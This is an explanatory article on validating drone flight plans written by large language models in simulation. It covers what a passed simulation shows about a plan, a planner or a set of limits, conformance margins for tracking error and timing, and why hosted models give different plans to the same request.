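# When simulation evidence still applies to a drone plan written by a language model

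## From a written request to a flight, and where the plan can change

A drone that flies without a pilot at the controls needs instructions. Until recently, a person had to write them by placing waypoints on a map or by programming, which can be a lot of work. *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* (Crase, Pywell and Rosser, 2025) gives the example of a 100 km shark patrol along a coastline. A pilot in a small aeroplane would just follow the shore, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a flight plan with hundreds of waypoints. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write such a plan from a sentence or two of plain English.

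Few teams do this outside research yet. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) surveyed 52 drone developers for *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*. About 40% had tried to use a language model with a drone, and only 19% of teams had deployed the result.

Programmers typically run a drone program in a simulator before using it on an aircraft. The same practice suits a program written by a language model, but the model can write a new plan in seconds, at the launch site or in mid-flight, and nobody will have simulated it.

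The *plan* is the set of instructions that determines a flight. It can be a list of waypoints, a sequence of calls to ready-made functions (called tools) or a program. The *planner* is whatever produces plans, which here means the language model together with its prompt, tools and settings. The *autopilot* is the onboard software, such as PX4 or ArduPilot, that stabilizes the aircraft and flies the mission items it holds.

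### A roof survey

This example is invented and uses round numbers. An operator wants photographs of a warehouse roof, 180 m on a side. A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has to visit sixteen points in a 4 by 4 grid, with 60 m between neighbours, and hover for 10 s at each. It takes off from a pad on the roof, flies 100 m to the first point, covers the grid row by row, back and forth (900 m), and flies 100 m back to the pad, for a total of 1,100 m. A *geofence*, a boundary that software stops the aircraft from crossing, runs 30 m outside the grid on every side.

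| | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flying between points | 1,100 m at 5 m/s | 220 s |
| Hovering | 16 × 10 s | 160 s |
| Climb and descent | | 40 s |
| **Whole flight** | | **420 s** |
| Full battery | | 720 s |
| Reserve at landing | a quarter of 720 s | 180 s |
| Time the flight may use | 720 − 180 s | 540 s |
| **Spare** | 540 − 420 s | **120 s** |

The example counts battery charge in seconds to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, although climbing draws more power than hovering. A *requirement* is a checkable property of a flight, and the example has two: the drone must stay inside the fence and land with at least a quarter of the battery left. The *margin* is how far a simulated flight was from breaking a requirement, in the requirement's own units. Here the margins are 30 m for the fence and 120 s for the battery.

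*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested language models on ten missions, including one of this shape, a 4 by 4 survey with sixteen waypoints. It was the longest mission, with more than ten minutes in the air, and three of its nine scored flights passed.

### The forms the request takes

The operator types a request such as "Photograph the roof on a four-by-four grid at 60 m spacing, hover ten seconds at each point, then come back and land." The request doesn't specify the order of the points, the speed or the height, so a later step has to fill them in.

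Software around the model always places that sentence in a longer prompt, the full text that goes into the model, and most of the prompt comes from elsewhere. Astu and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroGen*, write the step as P = f(M, A, C), where M is the request, A the descriptions of the functions that the program may call, C the context, and P the resulting program. Part of the context, such as the coordinate conventions, stays the same from mission to mission. The rest describes the particular drone, the computers and image-recognition models available to it, and the site with its obstacles and flight corridors. Programs for five test missions that went beyond plain navigation succeeded in 8% of runs without this second part and in every run with all of it.

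Some of the context in a prompt can change from one minute to the next. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) keeps the tools, rules and output format in a fixed part of the prompt, and assembles the rest at the time of the request from the task, the drone's current state and the objects its perception software has located. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, includes every drone's current coordinates in its prompts. The printed example gives them to a tenth of a metre, followed by the command "Form a triangle around the center." If one drone moves ten centimetres, the same command produces a different prompt.

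The model returns text in a prescribed structure. For the request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the planner that Uysal and colleagues built returns two tool calls, takeoff(5) and forward(3). In Astu and Simmhan's work, the model writes whole programs of 70 to 407 lines from requests of about a hundred words or fewer. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model does much less. It extracts the kinds of places and the constraints from the pilot's instructions, and conventional algorithms then choose the route, the waypoints and the takeoff and landing patterns. Those algorithms are also part of the planner, because a change in any of them can change the plan.

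For the autopilot to fly the roof survey by itself, software must turn the plan into mission items. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, part of the message standard that PX4 and ArduPilot share, defines an item as a command with up to seven parameters, the last three of which usually hold a position. Latitude and longitude are sent as whole numbers in units of ten-millionths of a degree, about a centimetre on the ground. A separate field sets the frame of reference, which determines whether an altitude of 20 m is measured from the launch point, sea level or the terrain below. Nineteen items would be enough for the roof survey: a takeoff, a speed setting, sixteen timed hovers and a landing. A plan written as a program can skip this translation and instead run on a computer, sending its commands one after another during the flight.

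The next step is a simulated flight. PX4's *Simulation* documentation describes a setup in which the real flight code runs while a computer model of the aircraft supplies the sensor readings and responds to the motor commands. The code can run on an ordinary computer (software-in-the-loop) or on the actual flight controller board (hardware-in-the-loop). The operator records the flight and checks the record against the requirements. *Simulation evidence* is the record that a plan, or a sample of plans, met stated requirements in simulated flights under stated conditions. For the roof survey, the record might show that in still air, with a full battery, the flight took 420 s and never came closer than 30 m to the fence.

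Simulated flights expose errors that inspecting the program misses. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) checked 293 generated programs in stages. Of these, 151 had valid syntax, called functions that exist and appeared to match the request, but only 48 of those also behaved correctly in simulated flight. In the other simulations, some drones hit obstacles, flew at the wrong altitude or left part of a survey area uncovered.

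To upload the plan to the aircraft, the ground station sends the number of items, and the autopilot requests each item in order. After receiving the last one, the autopilot sends an acknowledgement and discards the old mission. Operators upload and clear geofences separately from missions, as ArduPilot's *Mission Upload / Download* page explains, and one type of fence, a circle centred on the home position, moves whenever home moves. The fence can therefore change while the mission stays the same. According to PX4's *Geofence* documentation, the fence can be set to trigger an immediate return when breached, or only a warning, which does not stop the aircraft. In the system of Yuan and colleagues, the pilot can also move waypoints by hand after the path has reached the control software.

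Crase and colleagues note that switching from the simulated aircraft to the real one can be as simple as changing a port or network address, but the flown plan is not always the simulated one. For AeroEval, Astu and colleagues flew three accepted missions on a DJI Tello, a small drone with a small battery, and shortened the distances to suit it. Such reductions can be large. In the earlier AeroGen work, which also used a Tello, the delivery mission covered 600 m at 10 m altitude in the simulator and 42 m at 2 m altitude in a field. All three AeroEval flights succeeded, with one run each. This is some evidence that the programs' logic carries over, although the simulator had tested different paths.

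During flight, the autopilot corrects the aircraft's attitude hundreds of times a second. A language model is too slow to do this. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the median time for a single reply was 0.6 to 3.1 s, depending on the model. In some systems, the autopilot or a server holds the complete mission and can finish it without the model. In others, the model issues one command at a time and builds the plan as the drone flies.

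### Where the flown plan can part from the tested one

Suppose the operator simulates the roof survey on Tuesday, it passes with 120 s to spare, and the real flight is on Wednesday.

The plan can differ because the model can answer the same request differently. If the operator did not save Tuesday's plan and types the same sentence on Wednesday, the model may produce another plan, since language models usually choose their words partly by chance. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibility that identical inputs produce different control outputs among the difficulties of the field. Suppose Tuesday's plan flew the rows back and forth, and Wednesday's flies every row from the same side, crossing back over the roof each time. Both are reasonable answers to the request, but the second path is about 1,550 m long, the flight takes 510 s, and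 the spare time drops from 120 s to 30 s. A still longer path could break the battery requirement, and Tuesday's simulation would not have shown this. Ramos Silva and Burke saw the effect in whole flights. When they repeated 17 simulated trials that had passed, 14 passed again.

An operator may also deliberately regenerate the plan just before takeoff to account for the day's conditions, which changes the prompt. If Wednesday's battery is an old one that lasts 600 s, keeping a quarter in reserve leaves 450 s, only 30 s more than the tested plan needs. The model might respond by raising the speed or dropping two of the sixteen points. Either change could be sensible, but the result would be a new plan. This would happen even with a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

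Finally, the model can replan in flight. At the seventh point, the operator notices a dark patch near a skylight and asks for a closer look, and the model rewrites the rest of the mission. Replanning can also happen without a request from a person. Uysal and colleagues' system calls the model again when a tool call fails, and in Iannoli and colleagues' system the model makes decisions from takeoff to landing. A change made in flight has to start from the drone's current position and remaining charge, and there is little time to examine it. If the operator had stored Tuesday's plan and uploaded that copy, neither chance variation nor regeneration could have changed the mission before takeoff, but the request for a closer look could still have changed it in flight.

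Even if the aircraft flies exactly the tested plan, the simulator may have misrepresented the wind or the sensors. This is a fault in the simulation, separate from any change to the plan, and more care with the plan won't fix it.

### Plans that leave choices open

The roof survey plan has a number for every position, speed and hovering time before takeoff. The plan "Go to the person in the red vest" can produce different flights from the same wording, depending on where the person is standing.

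Several published systems work this way. One of Astu and Simmhan's missions has the drone search an 8 m by 4 m area for a person in a hazard vest, and start following once the camera software detects one. *AeroSkill* (Huo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to circle a tree at a radius of 1 m, pass a car on its right and land to the right of a streetlamp. A language model breaks the instruction into steps once, at the start. During the flight, the vision system finds the car and the streetlamp, and a separate estimator decides when each step is finished. On real aircraft, the system completed 51 of 100 long instructions. One of Ramos Silva and Burke's missions sends the drone to the nearest hospital, which the language model looks up in a map service during the task.

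What a simulation can check depends on whether the plan is fixed or open. For a fixed plan, the tester can compare the simulated path with the expected one, point by point; Astu and Simmhan allow a deviation of 0.2 m. An open plan has many correct paths, so they check whether the drone covered the area, switched to following after the detection, and kept clear of obstacles. The result still depends on where the simulated person stood. A target's position can also matter for a fixed plan. Uysal and colleagues' planner fixes its steps in advance from a snapshot of the scene, and they call this brittle when a target moves between planning and execution.

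The line between following a fixed plan and replanning in flight is not always sharp. In *TypeFly* (2023), an early system of this kind, a plan can call `probe`, which sends the language model a question during the flight. For the task "Go to the edible object behind you", the drone turns round and the model then judges whether anything in view is edible. The operator could have simulated this same program before takeoff, but where the drone flies depends partly on a reply the model gives only during the flight.

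## What a passed simulation shows: a claim about a plan, a planner or a set of limits

When the roof survey passes in the simulator on Tuesday, the operator may want to conclude one of three things:

- **The plan claim:** this plan met the requirements under the tested conditions.
- **The planner claim:** this planner produces acceptable plans with at least a stated probability, such as 95%.
- **The limits claim:** any plan that obeys these limits meets the requirements.

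One passed simulation supports only a claim about the plan that was simulated. A claim about the planner requires simulating a sample of many plans, and a claim about a set of limits requires a reason to believe that even the worst plan within them would pass. An operator who simulates a plan on Tuesday, regenerates it on Wednesday and still relies on Tuesday's pass is treating evidence about one plan as evidence about the planner.

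### The four terms of the plan claim

The full plan claim is that plan P, flown by vehicle configuration V under conditions C, met requirement R. The vehicle configuration includes the airframe, the battery, the payload and the autopilot's firmware and settings. The conditions include the wind, the obstacles and the sensor errors that the simulator added. The tester has to simulate the exact plan the drone will fly, because the claim doesn't cover another plan that the language model writes for the same request.

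If any of the four terms changes, the claim loses its support unless a further argument covers the change. The table gives one example of each kind of change for the roof survey's battery requirement.

| Term | Tuesday's simulation | Wednesday's change | What could cover the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Rows back and forth, 420 s | Every row from the same side, 510 s | Arithmetic: the flight may use 540 s |
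| Vehicle | 720 s battery | 600 s battery | Arithmetic: the flight takes 420 s and may use 450 s |
| Conditions | Still air | Steady wind | A new simulation, because flying in wind can draw more power |
| Requirement | Land with a quarter of the battery | Land with a third | A second look at the recorded flight: it took 420 s and may use 480 s |

An argument that covers each change separately may not cover them together. The longer path passes with the 720 s battery and the shorter path passes with the 600 s battery, but the longer path fails with the 600 s battery because it needs 510 s and only 450 s are available.

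Astu and colleagues put a similar restriction on the programs that AeroEval accepts. Acceptance applies only to the mission and environment they evaluated, and the assumptions about the drone and its surroundings must still hold when the drone flies. When a program fails and the model rewrites it, the new version goes through all the checks again, because a correction to the flight path can introduce a coding error.

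### The margin argument

Even if all four terms stay the same, the aircraft will not follow the simulated path exactly, because gusts push it sideways and its position estimate is slightly wrong. Research on *conformance* covers how closely two systems, such as a model and the real machine, match in behavior, and which test results carry over from one to the other. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, measured the distance between the outputs of an original system and one derived from it. They gave rules for rewriting a requirement that the original meets into one that the derived system meets.

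The simplest result of this kind needs no rewriting and comes from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They defined the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any one moment, and a signal's robustness as how far it can move, by this measure, before it breaks the requirement. They proved that if a signal meets the requirement, so does any other signal whose distance from it is less than its robustness. For a clearance requirement, the robustness is the margin in metres.

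The proof for clearance takes one line. Let s(t) be the simulated position at time t, f(t) the flown position, and m any point on the obstacle. Then

|f(t) − m| ≥ |s(t) − m| − |f(t) − s(t)|.

If the last term never exceeds e, the flown clearance is at least the simulated clearance minus e. So if the drone met a clearance requirement by more than e in simulation, it also meets that requirement in flight.

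Suppose the drone must stay 5 m from a mast and its closest approach in simulation was 8 m, which gives a margin of 3 m. If the aircraft stays within 2 m of the simulated path, it stays at least 6 m from the mast, and the result holds. Now suppose the model regenerates the plan and puts the nearest waypoint 4 m from its old position. The clearance at that point is 4 m if the waypoint moved straight towards the mast, which violates the requirement, and 12 m if it moved directly away. The operator can't tell from the margin alone whether the new plan meets the requirement, and has to calculate the new clearance or simulate the new plan.

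Deviations also add up. If a waypoint moves 2 m towards the mast, that leaves 6 m of clearance, which is acceptable unless the aircraft also strays 2 m from its path.

The operator usually estimates e by comparing real flights with simulated ones. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) requires both systems to start from the same conditions and receive the same inputs, which for a drone include the plan. A tracking error of 2 m therefore measures the distance between the real and simulated flights of the same plan. It doesn't include the distance between Tuesday's plan and a regenerated one, and it may not hold for the new plan if that plan has sharper turns or a higher speed.

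They also give a reason to compare whole paths instead of just checking the requirement again on the real system. Written requirements leave out much of what a complex system does, so a system can meet all of them and still behave in some other undesirable way.

Since wind and sensor noise vary, e is rarely a fixed number. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) estimate it from paired runs. The tester runs both systems k times, records the largest gap in each pair, and sorts these gaps from smallest to largest. If the next pair is run under the same conditions, the probability is at least 1 − δ that its largest gap will be no greater than the recorded gap in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 pairs and δ = 5%, this is position 19, the largest recorded gap.

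They also proved how the probabilities combine. If the clearance is at least 8 m in 99% of simulated flights, and the aircraft stays within 2 m of the simulated path in 95% of flights, the real clearance is at least 6 m in at least 94% of flights. The 1% and 5% failure probabilities add because, in the worst case, the two kinds of failure never occur on the same flight. In an experiment with a simulated car and a 95% target, 50 pairs gave a bound of 0.78, which held in 98.7% of a thousand further runs. With 3,000 pairs, the bound was 0.71 and held in 95.2%. The bound from 50 pairs was looser but still usable.

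The margin argument also depends on how often the simulator and the aircraft record their positions, because the gap has to stay small between records too. At 5 m/s with one record per second, the drone can be 2.5 m from the nearest recorded position. A recorded clearance of 8 m then guarantees only 5.5 m, and the margin shrinks from 3 m to 0.5 m. Ten records per second reduce the loss to 0.25 m. Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise found that the sampling rate and the system's dynamics are essential to a sound verdict.

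### When the timing shifts

Suppose the drone flies exactly the simulated line past the mast, but three seconds late. At 5 m/s it is 15 m behind its simulated position, far more than the 3 m margin, yet it still clears the mast by 8 m. The operator can ignore timing and compare only the shapes of the paths when the obstacle doesn't move, but three seconds may matter a great deal if the obstacle is a swinging crane or a second drone.

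Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues handle this with separate allowances for time (τ) and space (ε). For every position on one path, the other must have a position less than ε away and less than τ earlier or later. The late drone passes this test with a very small ε if τ is slightly more than three seconds.

Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, compared two paths by stretching and compressing the timeline of one to match the other, while keeping everything on it in the same order. They proved that if one path meets a requirement, a nearby path meets a relaxed version with looser thresholds and wider time windows. Suppose the requirement allows between a and b seconds from one event to the next, and no event shifts by more than δ. The second path is then guaranteed to meet only the window from a − 2δ to b + 2δ, because one event can happen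 up to δ early and the other up to δ late.

For example, suppose the drone must reach each point of the roof grid 10 to 15 s after leaving the last one, and each event can happen up to 1 s earlier or later in flight than in simulation. A pass in simulation guarantees only 8 to 17 s in flight. To guarantee 10 to 15 s in flight, the tester must require 12 to 13 s in simulation. The roof survey takes 12 s for each 60 m leg, so it just meets this requirement.

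The simulator's settings can use up this kind of margin. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the numerical method for solving their equations, and changing the method was enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settled.

### Order, events, images and branches

The margin argument works for requirements on quantities that change gradually, such as clearance or altitude. Many mission requirements are of another kind.

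With separate allowances for time and space, two flights can count as close even if two actions one second apart swap places, provided the time allowance τ is two seconds. The method of Deshmukh and colleagues rules this out by keeping the timeline in order. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes kinds of conformance by which requirements carry over from the model to the real system. In *reachset conformance*, every value the real system produces must lie within the range that the model can produce at that time. This is enough to carry over the requirement that a drone never enters a forbidden area. In *trace conformance*, the model must be able to reproduce the whole sequence of values, so requirements about order carry over too.

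The difference can matter for the roof survey. Suppose the simulator gives each flight a constant position error of up to 2 m, so neighbouring photographs are always 60 m apart. In the real flight, the error drifts from 2 m east to 2 m west between two photographs, leaving them 56 m apart. The simulator can produce either error, but not both in the same flight. If the spacing had to be 58 to 62 m, the plan would pass every simulation and fail on the roof. The method of Lützow and colleagues chooses error ranges for the model that are just wide enough to reproduce the recorded runs, and bounds the probability that a new run falls outside them. They tested it on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot.

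**Events.** The difference between taking a photograph at the seventh point and not taking one can't be measured in metres, so Deshmukh and colleagues set the distance between different events to infinity. Mode changes raise the same problem. If the tester can observe mode switches, the definition of Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues also requires matching positions to come after the same number of switches. If the aircraft switches to its return-home mode in flight but never did so in simulation, the two flights are not close, even while their positions still agree.

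A plan may be required to produce a photograph that shows a crack in the roof. Flying within half a metre of the simulated position does little to ensure this, because glare or a shadow can hide the crack even when the drone is in exactly the right place. The tester would need separate evidence about the camera and the light.

If a drone's plan branches on a measurement, a tiny difference between the simulated and real readings can make the real flight follow a completely different path from the simulated one. In an example plan for a farm robot from *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), the robot takes the temperature at a tree, then measures carbon dioxide if the temperature is below 30 °C and takes a thermal picture otherwise. A reading of 29.9 °C in simulation and 30.1 °C in the orchard would lead to different actions.

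A single simulation follows only one branch. Zuzuárregui and Carpin instead translate the plan into a form that the model checker SPIN can search exhaustively for runs that break a logical formula for the mission. This covers both branches, but it checks only the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them, so the robot may still be unable to carry a step out. The formula can also be wrong, since a language model writes it from the same request, and in their experiments another language model judged whether example runs matched what the user wanted. A drone operator can combine the two methods by exploring the branches this way, simulating each one, and applying the margin argument within a branch. This requires many simulations if the plan has many branches, or if the drone can meet its target anywhere in a large area.

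### What the planner claim needs

If the plan will be written on the day of the flight, the tester can test the planner instead. The tester generates many plans for the kinds of requests and conditions expected in use, simulates them, and counts how many meet the requirements. The number of plans simulated limits how high a success probability the tester can claim. The plans can differ, but the model, prompt, tools, settings, vehicle, requirements, and mix of requests and conditions must stay the same. If the model or prompt changes, or a mission is of a type that wasn't in the sample, the claim no longer applies until the tester samples again.

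The planner tested must also be the one in use, including any checks around the model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Astu and colleagues found that the first program succeeded in 17 of 50 runs. When AeroEval checked each program and prompted the model for corrections, up to 15 programs per run, 44 of 50 runs ended with an accepted program. An operator who regenerates a plan at the launch site without time to simulate it can't rely on the 44-in-50 result, because the process behind it included simulation.

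Acceptance rates also varied widely between missions. All ten delivery runs with AeroEval ended with an accepted program, compared with six of ten radio tower inspections. An operator who mainly inspects towers is likely to see a rate closer to 60% than to the overall 88%. These counts may be too high, since they depend on an automatic judge. The part of AeroEval that judges flight paths accepted three of the 12 flights that experts rejected.

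A claim that 95% of a planner's plans will succeed still allows one in twenty to fail, without identifying which one. That failure rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a missed photograph, but if the drone could hit a mast, the operator should also check the particular plan before flying it.

### What the limits claim needs

When a plan changes mid-flight, there may be no time to simulate the new one, and the request may be unlike any in the tester's sample. A claim about limits avoids both problems because it covers every plan that obeys certain rules, whatever produced it.

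The battery requirement for the roof survey can be expressed as a limit on flying and hovering time. The flight can last at most 540 s, and climbing and descending take 40 s, which leaves 500 s. Tuesday's plan needs 380 s. A plan that flies every row from the same side needs 470 s, so it is within the limit even though nobody has simulated it. Adding a closer look at the skylight to Tuesday's plan takes another 100 m of flying and 20 s of hovering, which brings the total to 420 s, also within the limit.

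A claim about a set of limits is only as reliable as the formula for flight time. The tester should look for cases where the formula fails, using plans close to the limit with many short legs and sharp turns, in the strongest wind the operator will accept. The claim still depends on the vehicle and the conditions. With the 600 s battery, the limit falls to 410 s, and the same-side rows and the closer look both exceed it.

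For limits on position, the margin argument reduces the number of simulations needed. *Temporal Logic Verification Using Simulation* explains that one simulated path can cover all neighbouring paths that stay within its robustness margin, so a more robust system needs fewer simulations. Suppose the model may move one waypoint anywhere in a square 10 m on a side, and the tracking error is 2 m. If every simulated path has a margin of 3 m, subtracting the tracking error leaves 1 m. Each simulation then covers waypoints less than 1 m away, and the tester needs an 8 by 8 grid of 64 simulations. With margins of 7 m, four simulations are enough. The calculation assumes that moving a waypoint by a metre moves no part of the path by more than a metre. The tester should confirm this for the way the autopilot flies its turns.

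The claim also requires software outside the model to enforce the limits. Ramos Silva and Burke ran 110 trials in which a request would have taken a simulated drone out of its permitted zone. The models declined 48 times, the server blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left the zone. They present this as an observation under test conditions, not a guarantee. In testing, they also found and fixed faults in the safety software, including an altitude check that could have hidden a fence breach. Such a fault invalidates the claim about limits even when the limits themselves are right.

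Such limits don't ensure that the mission succeeds. A drone can stay inside the fence and save its battery without photographing anything, for example by taking off, hovering briefly over its pad and landing.

### Which claim each way of operating needs

A *frozen mission* is a validated plan that the operator stores with everything that determines its meaning and leaves unchanged until flight. It requires only the claim about the plan. The table compares it with regenerating the plan before takeoff and replanning in flight. All three approaches depend on the vehicle and the conditions, and monitors can check some of those conditions during flight.

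| Way of operating | Claim it needs | What to test | What must stay the same | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | Plan claim | The exact plan that will fly | Plan, vehicle, conditions and requirements, except for changes that a margin or another argument covers | An edited waypoint, a weaker battery or stronger wind, without such an argument |
| **Regenerated before takeoff** | Planner claim, or a new plan claim if the operator simulates the new plan | A sample of plans from the same planner | Model, prompt, tools and settings; mix of requests; vehicle, conditions and requirements | A model update, an edited prompt or an untested type of mission |
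| **Replanned in flight** | Limits claim | The worst plans that the limits allow, and the software that enforces them | Limits and their enforcement; vehicle, conditions and requirements | A change that gets past the limits, or a vehicle or conditions outside those tested |

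## Why the same request gives different plans, and how to measure the difference

Before relying on a planner, the tester needs to know how much its plans vary. They vary because the model picks its words partly by chance, the server rounds numbers differently when it is busy, the provider changes the model or the software around it, and the prompt changes. An operator can remove some of this variation and should measure the rest.

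### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random. Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 80% and 4 a probability of 15% after `speed =`. About one plan in seven will then set the speed of the roof survey to 4 m/s. At that speed the flight takes 475 s instead of 420 s, and the spare time falls from 120 s to 65 s.

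The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. At other temperatures, the operator can fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, so that the draws repeat from run to run.

Several leading hosted models no longer let the user set the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra does not support a custom value. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page warns that the model ignores custom values, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude 5 Sonnet does too. If an old script still sets the temperature to zero, the setting may have no effect without producing an error message.

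### Rounding that depends on the server's load

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and processes them together. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called *kernels*, divide up long sums in a way that depends partly on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts, which adds the same numbers in a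 different order.

The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't matter, because the highest-scoring token stays the same. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the variation to changes in batch size. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit, which counts against a common explanation that the variation comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The results changed only when the batch size did, and a user can't see or control which other requests are in the batch.

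They then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

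Later measurements show that the effect can change the final answer as well as the wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) also varied the type and number of GPUs. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write a long chain of thought before the answer, and a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain. The paper's remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which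 makes the rounding errors much smaller.

### What repeatable serving offers in 2026

Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 s to produce 1,000 short answers with standard kernels and 55 s with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 s, about 60% longer than the standard kernels. That slowdown would hardly matter for a single roof survey plan.

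The slowdown matters more to a company serving many customers at once. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request for a repeatable answer forces its whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification. Faster methods are arriving, and Xin and colleagues report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and the similar program vLLM.

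An operator who runs an open model on their own hardware can use these modes today. With a fixed seed, vLLM's mode also gives repeatable answers at temperatures above zero. The mode is still in beta, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists the models its developers have checked. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' raw scores bit by bit, which is a stricter test than comparing text. In vLLM's mode, the scores matched every time for Llama 3.1 8B, which is on the list, but the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test for Gemma 3 4B, which is not on it. The hardware and software also have to stay the same, since a different GPU or a new software version can change the order of addition.

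Hosted services give weaker guarantees of repeatability. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page says that a fixed seed produces identical output only on a "best effort" basis, without a guarantee. Cohere says that consecutive requests with the same seed produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

Qin, Du and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. If a repeatable planner leaves out the sixteenth point of the roof survey, it will leave it out every time. Repeatability does help the tester find such a fault, because the same prompt reproduces it.

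### When the provider changes the model

A hosted model can change from one day to the next even if the operator changes nothing. Sometimes the provider redirects the same model name to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whatever model is current in ChatGPT, and the company moved it to a new version in August, October and November.

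An exact model name gives more, but not complete, protection. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model's name will not change. But the software around the model, including the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. A repair can have a larger effect. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A planner that used either model to read a site map from an image could have produced different plans the next day.

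Moving to a newer model can also change the default settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model uses medium thinking effort when a request doesn't specify a level, whereas Claude Opus 5 used high. The operator can also have another model answer when Opus 5.5 declines a request. A tester who uses this option should record which model wrote each plan, because otherwise the sample may mix plans from two models.

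### When the context changes

A repeatable model gives the same answer only to the same prompt. If the software around the model inserts the time of day, the prompt changes every minute, and a battery reading of 97% instead of 100% changes it too. The changed tokens affect all the scores that the model computes after them, so even a detail irrelevant to the mission can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

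Some of these changes should alter the plan. A weak battery is a good reason to fly a shorter route, and if a map service returns a different hospital as the nearest, the drone should go there. The time of day probably doesn't matter for the roof survey, so the operator can leave it out of the prompt to remove one source of variation.

Larger changes to the context have large effects. Astu and Simmhan left out one kind of information at a time from the prompts for their five AeroGen missions. With the full context, every run succeeded. The success rate fell to 80% without the description of the drone, 60% without the description of the site, and 24% without the list of available computers and image-recognition models. When they removed all the example programs, every mission failed. Each of these changes removed a whole block of text, so an operator can't infer from them how much three percentage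 points of battery charge would matter. The operator has to measure that on the planner in use.

### Ten runs of each of five missions

The AeroEval experiments of Astu and colleagues (October 2026) show how much results can vary when a model gets nearly the same request again. The team ran each of five missions ten times with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The prompts and settings stayed the same except for one obstacle parameter in the site description, so the results include the effect of this small change in context.

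| Mission | First program succeeded | Accepted after checks and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to three places | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Search for a person and follow | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **All** | **17 of 50** | **44 of 50** |

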